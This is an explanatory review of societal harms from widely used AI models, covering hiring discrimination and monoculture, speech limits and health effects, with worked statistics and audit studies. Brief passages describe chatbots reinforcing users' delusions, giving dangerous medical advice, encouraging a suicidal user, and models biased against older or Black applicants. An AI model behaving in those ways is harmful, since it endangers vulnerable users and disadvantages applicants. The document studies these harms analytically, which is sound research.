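# Societal harms of large AI models at scale: discrimination, limits on speech and effects on health

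## What counts as a societal harm of AI, and what "at scale" means

A large AI model is a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, that many organisations use and build products on. More than a billion people use such products for advice and writing, and employers and public offices use them to sort applicants. Research on the societal harms of these models deals mainly with discrimination, limits on what people can say or find out, and damage to health. In each area, an error too slight or too rare to matter in one conversation can still do a good deal of damage across a population.

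Hiring is a well-documented case, although the technology is simpler than a chatbot. The vendor pymetrics had job applicants play 12 or 16 short online games to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, it trained a small classifier on the gameplay of at least fifty current employees in that role, then used the classifier to mark every applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the vendor's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

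The hiring platform pymetrics kept an applicant's gameplay and reused it for 330 days, so the next employer on the platform judged her on the same games. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Researchers call it *systemic rejection* when one person is rejected everywhere she applies. To a single applicant, a bad mark looks like an ordinary disappointment, perhaps because she was a poor fit and can try elsewhere.

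Across the labour market, the harm can be measured in missed recommendations. For positions with marked racial disparities, the classifiers would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants if they had recommended every group at the rate of the most favoured one. This loss is visible only in the total, because no individual applicant can show that theirs was one of those applications.

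The case is limited because the records do not show who would have done the jobs well, and an employer could still interview someone with a bad mark. Bommasani and colleagues think such an interview is unlikely, given an average of 2,404 applications per position, so they count a bad mark as a rejection.

This kind of damage is a *sociotechnical harm*. It arises from a model together with the people and institutions that use it, so nobody could identify it by examining the model alone. People missed out on interviews because recruiters with more applications than they could read relied on the classifiers' numbers, and because so many employers had bought from the same vendor.

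### Bias, unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

*Bias* means a systematic difference in a model's output associated with a group trait, whether or not it harms anyone. *Discrimination* means worse treatment or outcomes for a protected group in a real decision. A model that writes warmer reference letters for men than for women is biased, and discrimination follows if a university relies on the letters and admits fewer women as a result. Bias does not always lead to discrimination, because an admissions officer may discount the letters. An employer can also discriminate with an unbiased model, for instance by running it only on applications from certain districts.

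American employment law recognises two theories of discrimination, and the difference between them affects how one tests a model. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that *disparate treatment* occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, while *disparate impact* occurs when a practice that appears neutral harms one group more than others. A court can find disparate impact unlawful without proof of intent. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the Supreme Court introduced disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. in 1971, and Congress later wrote it into statute. An employer can still defend a practice that produces unequal outcomes as related to the job and necessary to the business.

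In a *counterfactual audit*, a tester checks for unequal treatment by changing one trait, such as the name on a CV, and comparing the model's outputs. A model can pass such an audit and still produce unequal outcomes, because it may rely on something that correlates with race or sex. The pymetrics games contained no names or overt demographic information, and the vendor tried to remove bias from each classifier, but disparities still appeared.

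The usual measure of unequal outcomes is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a screening tool passes 38% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally take a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. Analysts also check whether chance could explain the gap, which depends heavily on how many people were screened. With 100 women and 100 men, the standard test for comparing two proportions gives a value of 1.71, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. With 1,000 of each, the same pass rates give 5.4. A small employer could therefore use the tool for years without enough data to detect the gap, while its vendor could have enough within a week.

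The ratio is insensitive when most people pass. If a tool accepts 95% of one group and 99% of another, the ratio is 0.96, yet the tool rejects members of the first group five times as often. The ratio also depends on which applications are pooled. Suppose one position accepts 60% of men and 30% of women, a second does the reverse, and equal numbers of men and women apply to each. The pooled ratio is 1.0, but the ratio at each position is 0.5. Something similar happened at pymetrics. Across all applications, the classifiers recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions. They argue that positions should be measured separately because the federal standard concerns particular jobs and was not written with a vendor that serves 156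 employers in mind.

The legal standing of disparate impact is in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared the federal approach to it unlawful and proposed to confine liability to "irrational or arbitrary practices" with no plausible connection to the job. Its main objection, quoted in CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*, is that the threat of liability pushes employers into race-based decisions. The opinion binds federal agencies but not courts. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, with a projected effective date of January 2027. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue under the statute. The impact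 ratio is a useful statistic even if the rule is rescinded.

### Speech and health

Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, freedom of expression includes the freedom to seek and receive information as well as the freedom to speak. People hold this right primarily against states. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, restricts the government but not private companies, so a company's chatbot does not violate a user's constitutional rights by declining to draft a pamphlet.

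A private model's limits on speech matter more when the same model sits inside the word processor, the search engine and the school's tutoring software, and applies the same rule in each. This weakens the traditional answer to a private refusal, which is that the speaker can go elsewhere, as when one newspaper rejects an article and another prints it. The rule usually comes from *post-training*, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant with set manners and rules. It may produce a *refusal*, where the model declines to do what the user asked, or *steering*, where the model answers but slants or dilutes the answer. Users can see a refusal and work around it, but they probably won't suspect steering if they have nothing to compare the answer with.

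Developers have expressive freedom of their own, and a model that refused nothing would help with fraud and harassment. So the existence of limits is less of a concern than how uniform and hidden they are, and how easily users can avoid them. European law has moved some way towards treating large private services as responsible for rights. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess their effects on fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) calls this step controversial because it presupposes that users hold these rights against companies. The paper also describes moderation systems that flag posts from minority communities more often than other posts, an example of limits on speech coinciding with discrimination.

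Harms to health take several forms. A model may give wrong medical advice, so that someone delays treatment or takes the wrong dose. Long conversations may worsen a user's mental health, for example by reinforcing a delusion. Some users may become dependent, meaning that they struggle to cut down even when the habit crowds out sleep or company. Pollution from data centres can also harm people who have never used a model. The power plants and backup generators that supply the centres can emit fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and hearts of people who live downwind.

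The main difficulty in measuring effects on users is the *base rate*, which is how common a condition is regardless of AI use. Among hundreds of millions of users, many will have a psychotic episode or attempt suicide in any given year, and some of them will have talked to a chatbot the same week. A count of such cases proves little unless we know how many would have happened without AI. But a real increase of a few per cent would be a public health problem, and no individual doctor would notice it.

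### Three meanings of scale

Writers on AI use "scale" to mean size, reach or concentration. *Size* is the number of parameters in a model or the computation used to train it. *Reach* is the number of people or decisions the model affects. *Concentration* is how far separate decision-makers rely on the same model, vendor or training data.

A model's size is a poor guide to the harm it does. In the studies that Hacker and colleagues review, false statements become rarer as models grow, and larger models with suitable post-training show less of some explicit biases, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and OpenAI families. Much of the harm from fake nude images came from image models well behind the frontier. The number of people a system reaches is a better guide. The Digital Services Act uses this measure for platforms, placing the strictest duties on those with at least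 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Reach and concentration can also vary independently. Ten unrelated vendors that each screen a million applicants reach as many people as one vendor that screens ten million, but an applicant who fails with one of the ten has a fresh chance with the other nine. Researchers call the concentrated case a *monoculture*, in which many decision-makers use the same or similar algorithms. The pymetrics classifiers were tiny by current standards, so the case is evidence about concentration but provides little evidence about large AI models. Large models could make concentration harder to spot, since two rival vendors may have built on the same one.

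### When a harm is systemic

Reach alone does not make a harm systemic. ChatGPT once falsely connected a Norwegian man with the murder of children, a grave wrong to him, but one that Hacker and colleagues would leave outside the category if such cases remain exceptional. They use four criteria, which they distil from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems:

1. the damage is large in scale and scope, and affects much of a system;
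2. the harm is collective, in that it exceeds the sum of what individuals suffer;
3. it may be irreversible;
4. it spreads through connected parts of society in ways that nobody can fully predict.

(EU law defines "systemic risk" more narrowly.) In their view, discrimination by widely used models meets all four criteria. It can affect a substantial part of a protected group, it spreads from employment to housing and credit, the disadvantages compound, and apologizing or updating the model does not undo years of exclusion.

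This is an argument rather than a measurement, and the criteria have no thresholds, so applying them takes considerable judgement, as the hiring case shows. The case fits the criterion of scale well, since 30.7% of the Black applicants in the records applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group. Irreversibility is doubtful, because a rejected applicant can apply outside the platform, though long unemployment does lasting damage to some. The records contain nothing about effects beyond hiring.

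### Three layers of evaluation

If a harm depends on people and institutions as well as on a model, testing the model can supply only part of the evidence. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) takes this point from safety engineering. Engineers who handled hazardous materials in fixed processes could examine each component and add up the results. Where software and people interact freely, accidents come from the interactions, which component checks miss. The paper therefore proposes evaluating AI systems at three layers, each of which takes in more context.

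An AI system, such as a chatbot that people ask about drug doses, can be evaluated at three layers. At the *capability* layer, evaluators study the system and its parts, such as its training data and outputs, for example by counting wrong answers to a fixed set of questions. At the *human interaction* layer, they study whether users believe a wrong answer, whether they act on it, and whether this differs between a nurse and a frightened parent. Some effects at this layer, such as growing isolation, may take months to appear. At the *systemic impact* layer, they study the society, economy or environment around the system, for example whether poisonings rise in a region where many people have stopped phoning the pharmacist. Weidinger and colleagues note that some harms exist only at this layer, and that others are present in individual interactions but too small to detect there. The layers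 blend into one another, and evaluators can work on them in any order.

In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) collected every evaluation of generative AI they knew of, up to October 2023. Of these, 85.6% were at the capability layer, 9.1% at human interaction and 5.3% at systemic impact. There were gaps even at the capability layer. Of the 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 60 covered text only, and several bias tests considered only binary gender or skin colour.

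Those figures are now old, and a later count does not replace them. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. They graded each for detail from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). Developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77 and independent ones 2.64. Part of that gap comes from how the team searched, because they looked for independent papers on topics such as bias and privacy, and a paper on bias will naturally describe how it measured bias. The decline over time in the detail of developers' reporting is harder to explain this way. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues deliberately excluded effects on people and society,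 so we cannot tell from their count whether the 5.3% has grown.

The available evidence covers the three layers, capability, human interaction and systemic impact, unevenly. Theoretical work addresses systemic impact by deriving what should happen when many decisions depend on one model, but it doesn't observe actual decisions. Tests of models, including counterfactual audits, cover only the capability layer. Experiments on people who decide or write with AI cover human interaction, as do randomised trials of effects on health, though usually for a short time and with volunteers. Records of real hiring and welfare decisions come closest to measuring systemic impact, when a vendor or agency releases them. *Usage logs*, which are developers' records of real conversations, mostly cover human interaction, and they show what people asked but seldom what they did next. Clinical records and surveys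 can cover whole populations. Incident reports and lawsuits document human interaction in single cases, often in detail but without a base rate. Companies and regulators can use evidence from all three layers in their official assessments, but in 2023 they would have found little beyond the capability layer.

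## Theory: why small errors add up when one model serves many people

An error that hardly matters in one conversation or decision can seriously harm a population in four ways. It can recur many times (volume), hold the same people back at several successive steps (accumulation), affect them whichever service or decision-maker they turn to (correlation), or change the data the model later learns from and the habits of its users (feedback). Theorists agree on most of the arithmetic but disagree about correlation, particularly about whether a shared algorithm leaves people worse off than the mix of human and machine judgment it replaces.

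### Volume

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. The expected number of cases is that rate multiplied by the number of conversations, so if a billion people each held one conversation a week, there would be about 10,000 cases a week.

A developer who tested this chatbot before release would probably miss the problem. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n test prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate. With 1,000 prompts the chance is about 1%, and raising it to 95% takes roughly 300,000 prompts. Differences between groups are even harder to find. If the rate were one in 100,000 for one group of users and two in 100,000 for another, an evaluator would need about 2.4 million prompts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

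These figures assume the test prompts resemble a random sample of real conversations. Testers can find failures faster by choosing prompts likely to provoke them, such as questions about overdoses, but they learn little about how often those failures occur in ordinary use.

At a given failure rate, the number of cases depends on how many conversations take place, not on how many models handle them. A thousand different chatbots with the same failure rate would also produce 10,000 cases per billion conversations. If the websites and relatives that people would otherwise have consulted gave equally dangerous advice one time in 50,000, the chatbot would have halved the number of cases. With a single widely used model, however, the number can rise or fall faster, because one update can introduce an error for everyone or remove one.

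### Accumulation

Suppose an employer screens applicants in five stages, and each stage passes 80% of the men and 76% of the women who reach it. The impact ratio at every stage is 0.76 ÷ 0.80 = 0.95, well above the 0.8 warning line. But if 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, about 328 men and 254 women pass all five stages. The overall ratio is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, which is below the line. An auditor who checked each stage separately would see no cause for concern, and neither would five vendors who each supplied one stage.

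The calculation assumes that women who pass one stage meet the same disadvantage at the next, which is plausible if each stage measures something different. If all five stages used the same model score and cut-off, anyone who passed the first would pass the rest, and the overall ratio would stay at 0.95. A shared model can therefore limit how much disadvantage accumulates within one employer's process.

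A strict cut-off can magnify a small bias in a single step. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in two groups, and a model marks one group down by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the cut-off lets through half of the favoured group, the impact ratio is 0.92. If it lets through only the top 1% of that group, the ratio is 0.76. An employer with thousands of applicants for one opening must be at least that strict by the time it makes an offer.

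### Correlation

Correlation depends on concentration, whereas volume and accumulation would operate even if every employer decided independently. Let q be the share of applicants that each employer rejects, and k the number of employers an applicant tries. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all of them reject her is qᵏ. With an illustrative rejection rate of 40% and ten applications, that is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01% (roughly 105 people in a million). If all ten employers follow one shared model, the chance is 40%, or 400,000 people in a million. In both cases the average applicant receives four rejections and each employer rejects 40% of its applicants, so no employer could tell from its own records whether the decisions were independent.

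Real markets lie somewhere between these extremes. A simple way to represent them is to suppose that for a fraction c of applicants all employers follow the same verdict, while for everyone else they decide independently:

chance of rejection everywhere = c·q + (1 − c)·qᵏ

With c = 0.1, the result is about 4%, nearly 400 times the figure for independent employers. Bommasani and colleagues also found 4% at pymetrics, but the match is a coincidence and is not evidence that c was 0.1 there.

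If five of the ten employers use the shared model and the other five decide independently, the applicant faces six separate decisions, and the chance of rejection everywhere is 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. A few employers who decide independently therefore protect applicants a good deal. This is why c should not be read as the shared model's market share.

The baseline of 0.01% is also too low, because it treats all applicants as alike. Suppose half of them face a 10% chance of rejection at each employer and the other half a 70% chance. The average is still 40%, but now about 1.4% of applicants are rejected everywhere, even though the employers decide independently. Those applicants may simply lack a qualification that every employer wants. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, prove more generally that any pattern of agreement between models is compatible with independence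 if the analyst lets the cases differ in enough hidden ways. When they allowed some exam questions to be harder than others, much of the excess agreement that earlier studies had found between language models disappeared. But if all the models in a study have the same blind spot, the questions they get wrong will look like hard questions, and the analyst will miss the monoculture.

### Shared data and shared models

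Employers that buy different products can still make the same mistakes. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) propose in *Picking on the Same Person* that systems which share components, such as training data or an underlying model, will fail the same people more often. To measure this, they divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently, which is the product of their failure rates. A value of 1 means there is no excess. In the example of ten employers who all follow one model, the value would be over 3,800.

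One experiment used US census records to train three models that predicted whether a person was employed, how her income compared with the poverty line, and whether she had health insurance. The models learned either from the same people's records or from separate samples of the same population. Across this and two other datasets, sharing records generally increased the number of people whom every model got wrong, though there were exceptions. Average error rates were nearly identical either way, so checking accuracy would have missed the difference. Comparing racial groups would mostly have missed it too, because the increase in shared errors was larger for individuals than for groups.

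The results for shared models were mixed. On photographs of celebrities, classifiers trained from scratch failed the same people more often than classifiers built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suspect that CLIP's broad training kept the classifiers from learning patterns peculiar to the celebrity photographs. The image tasks were to detect earrings and necklaces, and the language experiments used RoBERTa, a small text model by today's standards, so the results are weak evidence on whether two recruiters who consult the same chatbot will reject the same people. They do show that systems built on the same base model will not necessarily make the same errors.

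*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors that arise from random choices during training, such as a model's starting values, from errors that arise from the data. When errors come from random choices, a vendor can train several models on the same data with different choices, and the chance that all of them fail the same person shrinks quickly as their number grows. Retraining does little about errors that come from the data. Suppose a certain kind of qualified applicant makes up one in 1,000 of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no such applicant, and every model trained on a sample without one lacks evidence that these applicants do well. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data, and Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid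 an increase of this kind. Models from many vendors could therefore all fail the same people if they learned from the same records.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

The losses described so far fall on applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers who share an algorithm can also lose, even when it is more accurate than any of their recruiters.

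In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms and hidden from both. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes but gives the same ranking to any firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available, and candidates accept any offer. Welfare means the total true value of the two hires and doesn't include the candidates' interests.

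The theorem makes two assumptions about ranking errors. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is still better, on average, than that list's runner-up. The other is that the second firm to hire does better when the first used a less accurate ranking, because the better candidates are then more likely to be left.

The argument starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a recruiter. If a firm's rival uses this algorithm, the firm does better with its own recruiter, because choosing from a fresh ranking of the remaining candidates works better than taking the runner-up from the list the rival has already used. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a level of accuracy at which the firm is indifferent between the two. If both firms use the algorithm at that point, their combined result equals that of a recruiter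 hiring first plus that of a recruiter hiring second, after a rival with the algorithm. If both used recruiters, the first part would stay the same but the second would be larger, because a rival with a less accurate recruiter leaves better candidates behind. Welfare is therefore higher without the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes slightly more accurate still, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

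The losses in the worked examples are small. With three candidates and bell-shaped errors, Kleinberg and Raghavan find a case where welfare is about 4% lower. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Some standard models of ranking errors violate the assumptions. In the Plackett–Luce model, for example, sharing a ranking has no effect. In another example, with 15 candidates, a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. The paradox disappears once the algorithm is accurate enough, because a nearly perfect ranking produces nearly perfect hires no matter how many firms use it.

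Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, put a ceiling on the loss for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. (This Kleinberg is Robert; the author of the 2021 paper is Jon.) They prove that the best achievable total is at most twice the total that firms reach when each chooses its ranking selfishly. Their condition is that every ranking must be at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If a ranking can be biased, so that the right order is only 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the ceiling rises to:

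1 + 1 ÷ (1 − δ)²

This equals 2 with no bias and 5 with δ = 0.5. If there is no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Kleinberg and colleagues find the basic result "rather reassuring". It is reassuring as a worst case, though halving the quality of hires would be a large loss in practice. It is least reassuring when the rankings systematically undervalue some candidates, which is the situation that matters most for discrimination.

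### Who goes without

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman object to correlated rejection on moral grounds. On their view, an employer's rule of discarding every CV in an old-fashioned typeface is foolish but wrongs nobody, because applicants have no general right to an employer who pursues its own interests efficiently. But if the same rule operates across most of a labour market, it shuts some people out of an important part of life. Exclusion on that scale requires a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. The objection holds even if the excluded people have no race, sex or other protected trait in common, so it could apply to a model that passes every test for discrimination.

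Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm need not exclude more people than separate ones would. The qᵏ calculation holds each employer's rejection rate at 40% whatever the others do, which assumes that independent employers have more jobs to fill than employers who share an algorithm. If 10,000 people compete for 6,000 jobs, 4,000 will go without under any system. Ten independent employers would each have to reject about 91% of applicants to leave 4,000 people without a job, because 0.91¹⁰ is roughly 0.4.

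The reply builds on *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), which models a market with many applicants and firms. Each firm estimates an applicant's true value with some random error and sets a cut-off that fills its openings. Under monoculture, all firms share the same estimate of each applicant. Otherwise, each firm has its own. The same number of people are hired in both cases, but not the same people. With independent estimates, an applicant gets a job if any firm's estimate of her clears the cut-off. When there are many firms, nearly everyone gets a few estimates that are too high, so luck roughly evens out and the strongest applicants get the jobs. With one shared estimate, luck doesn't even out, and a single error can leave a strong applicant without a job at any firm.

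Some applicants benefit from monoculture. Anyone good enough for one firm is good enough for all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. Peng and Garg conclude that applicants are better off on average, although a strong applicant who fears unemployment might prefer separate judgments. A shared estimate also reduces the advantage of applying widely. That could help poorer applicants, since US college applicants who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

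Peng and Garg's model assumes that all firms value the same qualities and that extreme errors are rare. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when extreme errors are common, independent hiring becomes close to a lottery. Peng and Garg also don't consider whether a shared algorithm might spread racial or class bias, which is the main worry about discrimination.

Hedden and Raghavan also consider bias against groups. If we know nothing about the algorithms, a given group is as likely to get no jobs under one shared algorithm (monoculture) as under 90 separate ones. A single algorithm seems more likely to rank a whole group last than all 90 are, but a group can also miss out when no algorithm ranks it last, for instance if its members come second everywhere. The chance of getting no jobs is higher under monoculture if every available algorithm is extremely biased against one group or another, and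 higher with separate algorithms if none is. Few hiring tools are likely to be biased enough to shut out a group entirely, and this comparison does not settle how the two systems differ on the more moderate disparities that an impact ratio measures.

The argument from a fixed number of jobs applies to employment, where one person's rejection is another's opportunity, and probably to university places, but not to speech or medical advice. Hedden and Raghavan use film awards as an example of a field without fixed places, since every jury can honour the same actor. Similarly, when a chatbot refuses to explain how to contest an eviction, nobody else receives the answer in that user's place. If every available model refuses the same question, more people go without an answer than if the models differed, and the qᵏ arithmetic applies more directly than it does to jobs.

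### One system or many

Even in hiring, the case for many separate judgments depends on those judgments being independent, and human judgments are not. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. An applicant with a strong accent could therefore meet the same prejudice at ten firms even if none of them used software. It is fairer to compare a shared algorithm with these correlated human errors, which makes the gap smaller than the one between 40% and 0.01%.

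Their most constructive argument is that a single system can contain many judgments, as in an *ensemble*, which combines several algorithms, for example by averaging their scores. In their simulations, 1,000 candidates had true values with a standard deviation of 1, and each firm's estimate added random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms that all used the average of everyone's estimates hired the best people, firms that used their own estimates came a close second, and firms that shared a single ordinary estimate did worst. Averaging helps because it cuts the typical error from 0.5 to 0.1 when there are 25 independent estimates.

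Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that an ensemble may be impractical. Somebody would have to collect the separate assessments, and if recruiters at every firm supplied them, there would be little point in building an algorithm. Averaging also removes only independent errors, so if all 25 assessments undervalue the same group by the same amount, their average will too.

A single system may be easier to check for discrimination, because hiring outcomes follow directly from its ranking. With many algorithms, outcomes also depend on how the rankings interact and the order in which firms hire, so it is harder to identify what caused a disparity. A single system has this advantage only if an auditor can get access to it and someone has the power to change it. Otherwise, sharing a system only spreads the vendor's errors to every firm that uses it.

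Hedden and Raghavan find another objection more persuasive: a shared system may stop learning. If the first few recruiters scroll past a candidate's profile, a hiring site may rate her as low quality and stop showing it, so the error goes uncorrected. With separate systems, another one might still show her profile. They prove that in a simple model where users always pick whatever currently looks best, separate groups of users are more likely, over a long enough time, to discover the better of two options than one group that shares all its information. Hiring forces some exploration because firms cannot all employ the same person, but in their simulations separate systems still learned more than an ordinary shared one. An ensemble learned as much as the separate systems and produced better hires. Real platforms also experiment deliberately, which further weakens the objection.

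### Feedback

A model's output can become part of what the next model learns. People publish AI-written text, developers gather text from the web, and some of the old model's slant enters the new one. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives a limit on how far this can go. Suppose each model adds at most δ to the bias in its training data, and each batch of new data contains m examples from people and n from models. The total amplification is then at most:

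(m + n) ÷ m × δ

A simplified calculation shows where the formula comes from. Let h be the human share of the new data and δ the bias each model adds. A fraction 1 − h of the first model's bias enters the next batch, and the next model adds another δ, for a total of δ + (1 − h)δ. Repeating this gives a series that sums to δ ÷ h, which matches the formula. If each model adds one percentage point of bias and people supply 20% of the data, the bias levels off at five points. If people supply 5%, it can reach 20 points. A steady share of human data keeps the bias from growing without limit, but the level it can reach rises steeply as that share shrinks.

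Hiring can also create a feedback loop. The pymetrics classifiers were trained on data about an employer's current staff, so anyone hired on a classifier's recommendation could later be used as an example of a good employee. Applicants rejected by the classifier would never appear in that data, so there would be no record of their work to show that rejecting them was a mistake.

The loop can also run through people's habits and beliefs. According to *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), models learn beliefs from people, reinforce them in conversation, and learn them again from what people write next, until a population may settle on something false. The paper supports this with simulations and real chat records. In the chat records, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after new GPT versions came out and stayed lower. The drop fits the hypothesis, but a new release can also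 change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for. Even if the loop is real, a loss of variety does not show that people have reached lasting agreement on false beliefs.

Feedback sometimes reduces concentration. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) examines a freight market in which language models choose on behalf of shippers, and prices, capacity and ratings respond to their choices. The models at first agree as strongly as monoculture theory predicts, but whether the agreement lasts depends on the market's institutions rather than on the models. In an ordinary market, for example, a carrier that everyone prefers fills up or raises its prices, and customers look elsewhere. A chatbot can give the same answer to any number of people, so this correction is probably weaker for speech and medical advice.

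### Harms that do not need scale

Some harms are serious even if they happen only once. A wrong dose can kill a patient, a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user may contribute to a death, and a false accusation can ruin someone's reputation. An employer who uses a biased tool to fill one vacancy can discriminate against a rejected applicant, even if no other employer uses it. Wider use affects the number of such cases, not how serious each one is.

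Systemic rejection and a uniform limit on speech are a different kind of harm, because they occur only when the alternatives fail in the same way.

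## Tests of models for discrimination

Researchers can give different large AI models the same job applications to see whether they would reject the same people, and they can do this without any employer's cooperation. They can also change an applicant's name or graduation year to see whether a model's decision changes. These tests measure bias rather than discrimination, because they don't examine what an employer or clinic does with the output.

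### How a counterfactual audit works

Economists developed the method of sending fictitious job applications to test human recruiters for discrimination. In one experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms. At the same employer, the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with distinctively White names than for applicants with distinctively Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) copied this experiment in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, replacing the recruiters with language models.

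An auditor starts with realistic files, such as candidate profiles. Gao and colleagues wrote profiles, each with a school, a degree and past employers, for 6,007 real American job postings. The auditor then copies each file and changes one trait, such as the name. Tests that change the name need many names per group, because any single name may also suggest a social class or an age.

Next the auditor asks the model for a verdict, usually several times, because its answers to the same request can vary. Gao and colleagues instead turned off the randomness in the model's answers. If the model has to choose between two candidates, the auditor also swaps their order. Suppose a model picks the first candidate listed 70% of the time, whatever the names. If the woman always came first, she would seem to have a 40-point advantage. Showing each pair in both orders cancels this out.

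Only pairs with different verdicts carry information about the effect of the name. Gao and colleagues gave 24,024 pairs to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. It advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired verdicts, gives a value of 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

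If the two candidates differ in their qualifications as well, the auditor needs a regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant:

callback rate = effects of race, sex and age + effects of fit with the job + effect of the occupation + error

It also helps to know how much a model's verdicts vary when nothing relevant has changed. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (*Before a Human Reads the Name*, 2026) cite work showing that edits unrelated to identity can change a model's answers, and they repeated some identical prompts to get a baseline for this variation.

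### Ten models before and after post-training

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) used all of these steps to look for biases that many models share. They tested ten open models from ten developers, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, before post-training (the base version) and after it.

The test used ten generated vacancies for each of 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, with two applicants per vacancy. Titles, skills and degrees came from real online data. One applicant in each pair received eight identities in turn, combining race (White or Black), sex (male or female) and age (under 35 or over 45). Names signalled race and sex, and the graduation year signalled age. A model chose between the two applicants 20 times per identity, ten times in each order, giving 121,600 choices for each version. The regression controlled for occupation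 and for how closely each applicant's title, degree and skills matched the vacancy.

Post-training lowered the callback rate of older applicants relative to younger ones by 3.6 percentage points on average, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to a gap of 10 points. After post-training, the gap against older applicants ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points across the models. The shifts on race and sex were less consistent. Post-training moved the models towards Black applicants by an average of 1.5 points, but this shift nearly disappears if Granite 4 and Google's Gemma 3 are excluded. The 1.1-point shift towards women roughly halves without one Nvidia model.

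Bone and colleagues count an applicant as systemically rejected if at least nine of the ten models choose her in fewer than half of the trials. The systemic rejection rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones. If a coin toss had decided which applicant each model favoured, the rate would have been about 1.1% (11 ÷ 1,024).

The systemic rejection rate rose largely because the models got better at the task. Fit with the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in callback rates for the base models and 16.5% after post-training, while race, sex and age explained about 1.5% both times. Models that select for fit tend to agree on which applicant fits better, so nearly all of them reject the weaker one. If ten models judged fit perfectly, they would agree on every pair, and about half of all applicants would count as systemically rejected. Employers would welcome part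 of the rise, and because the models choose between two applicants, each rejection gives the other applicant an interview.

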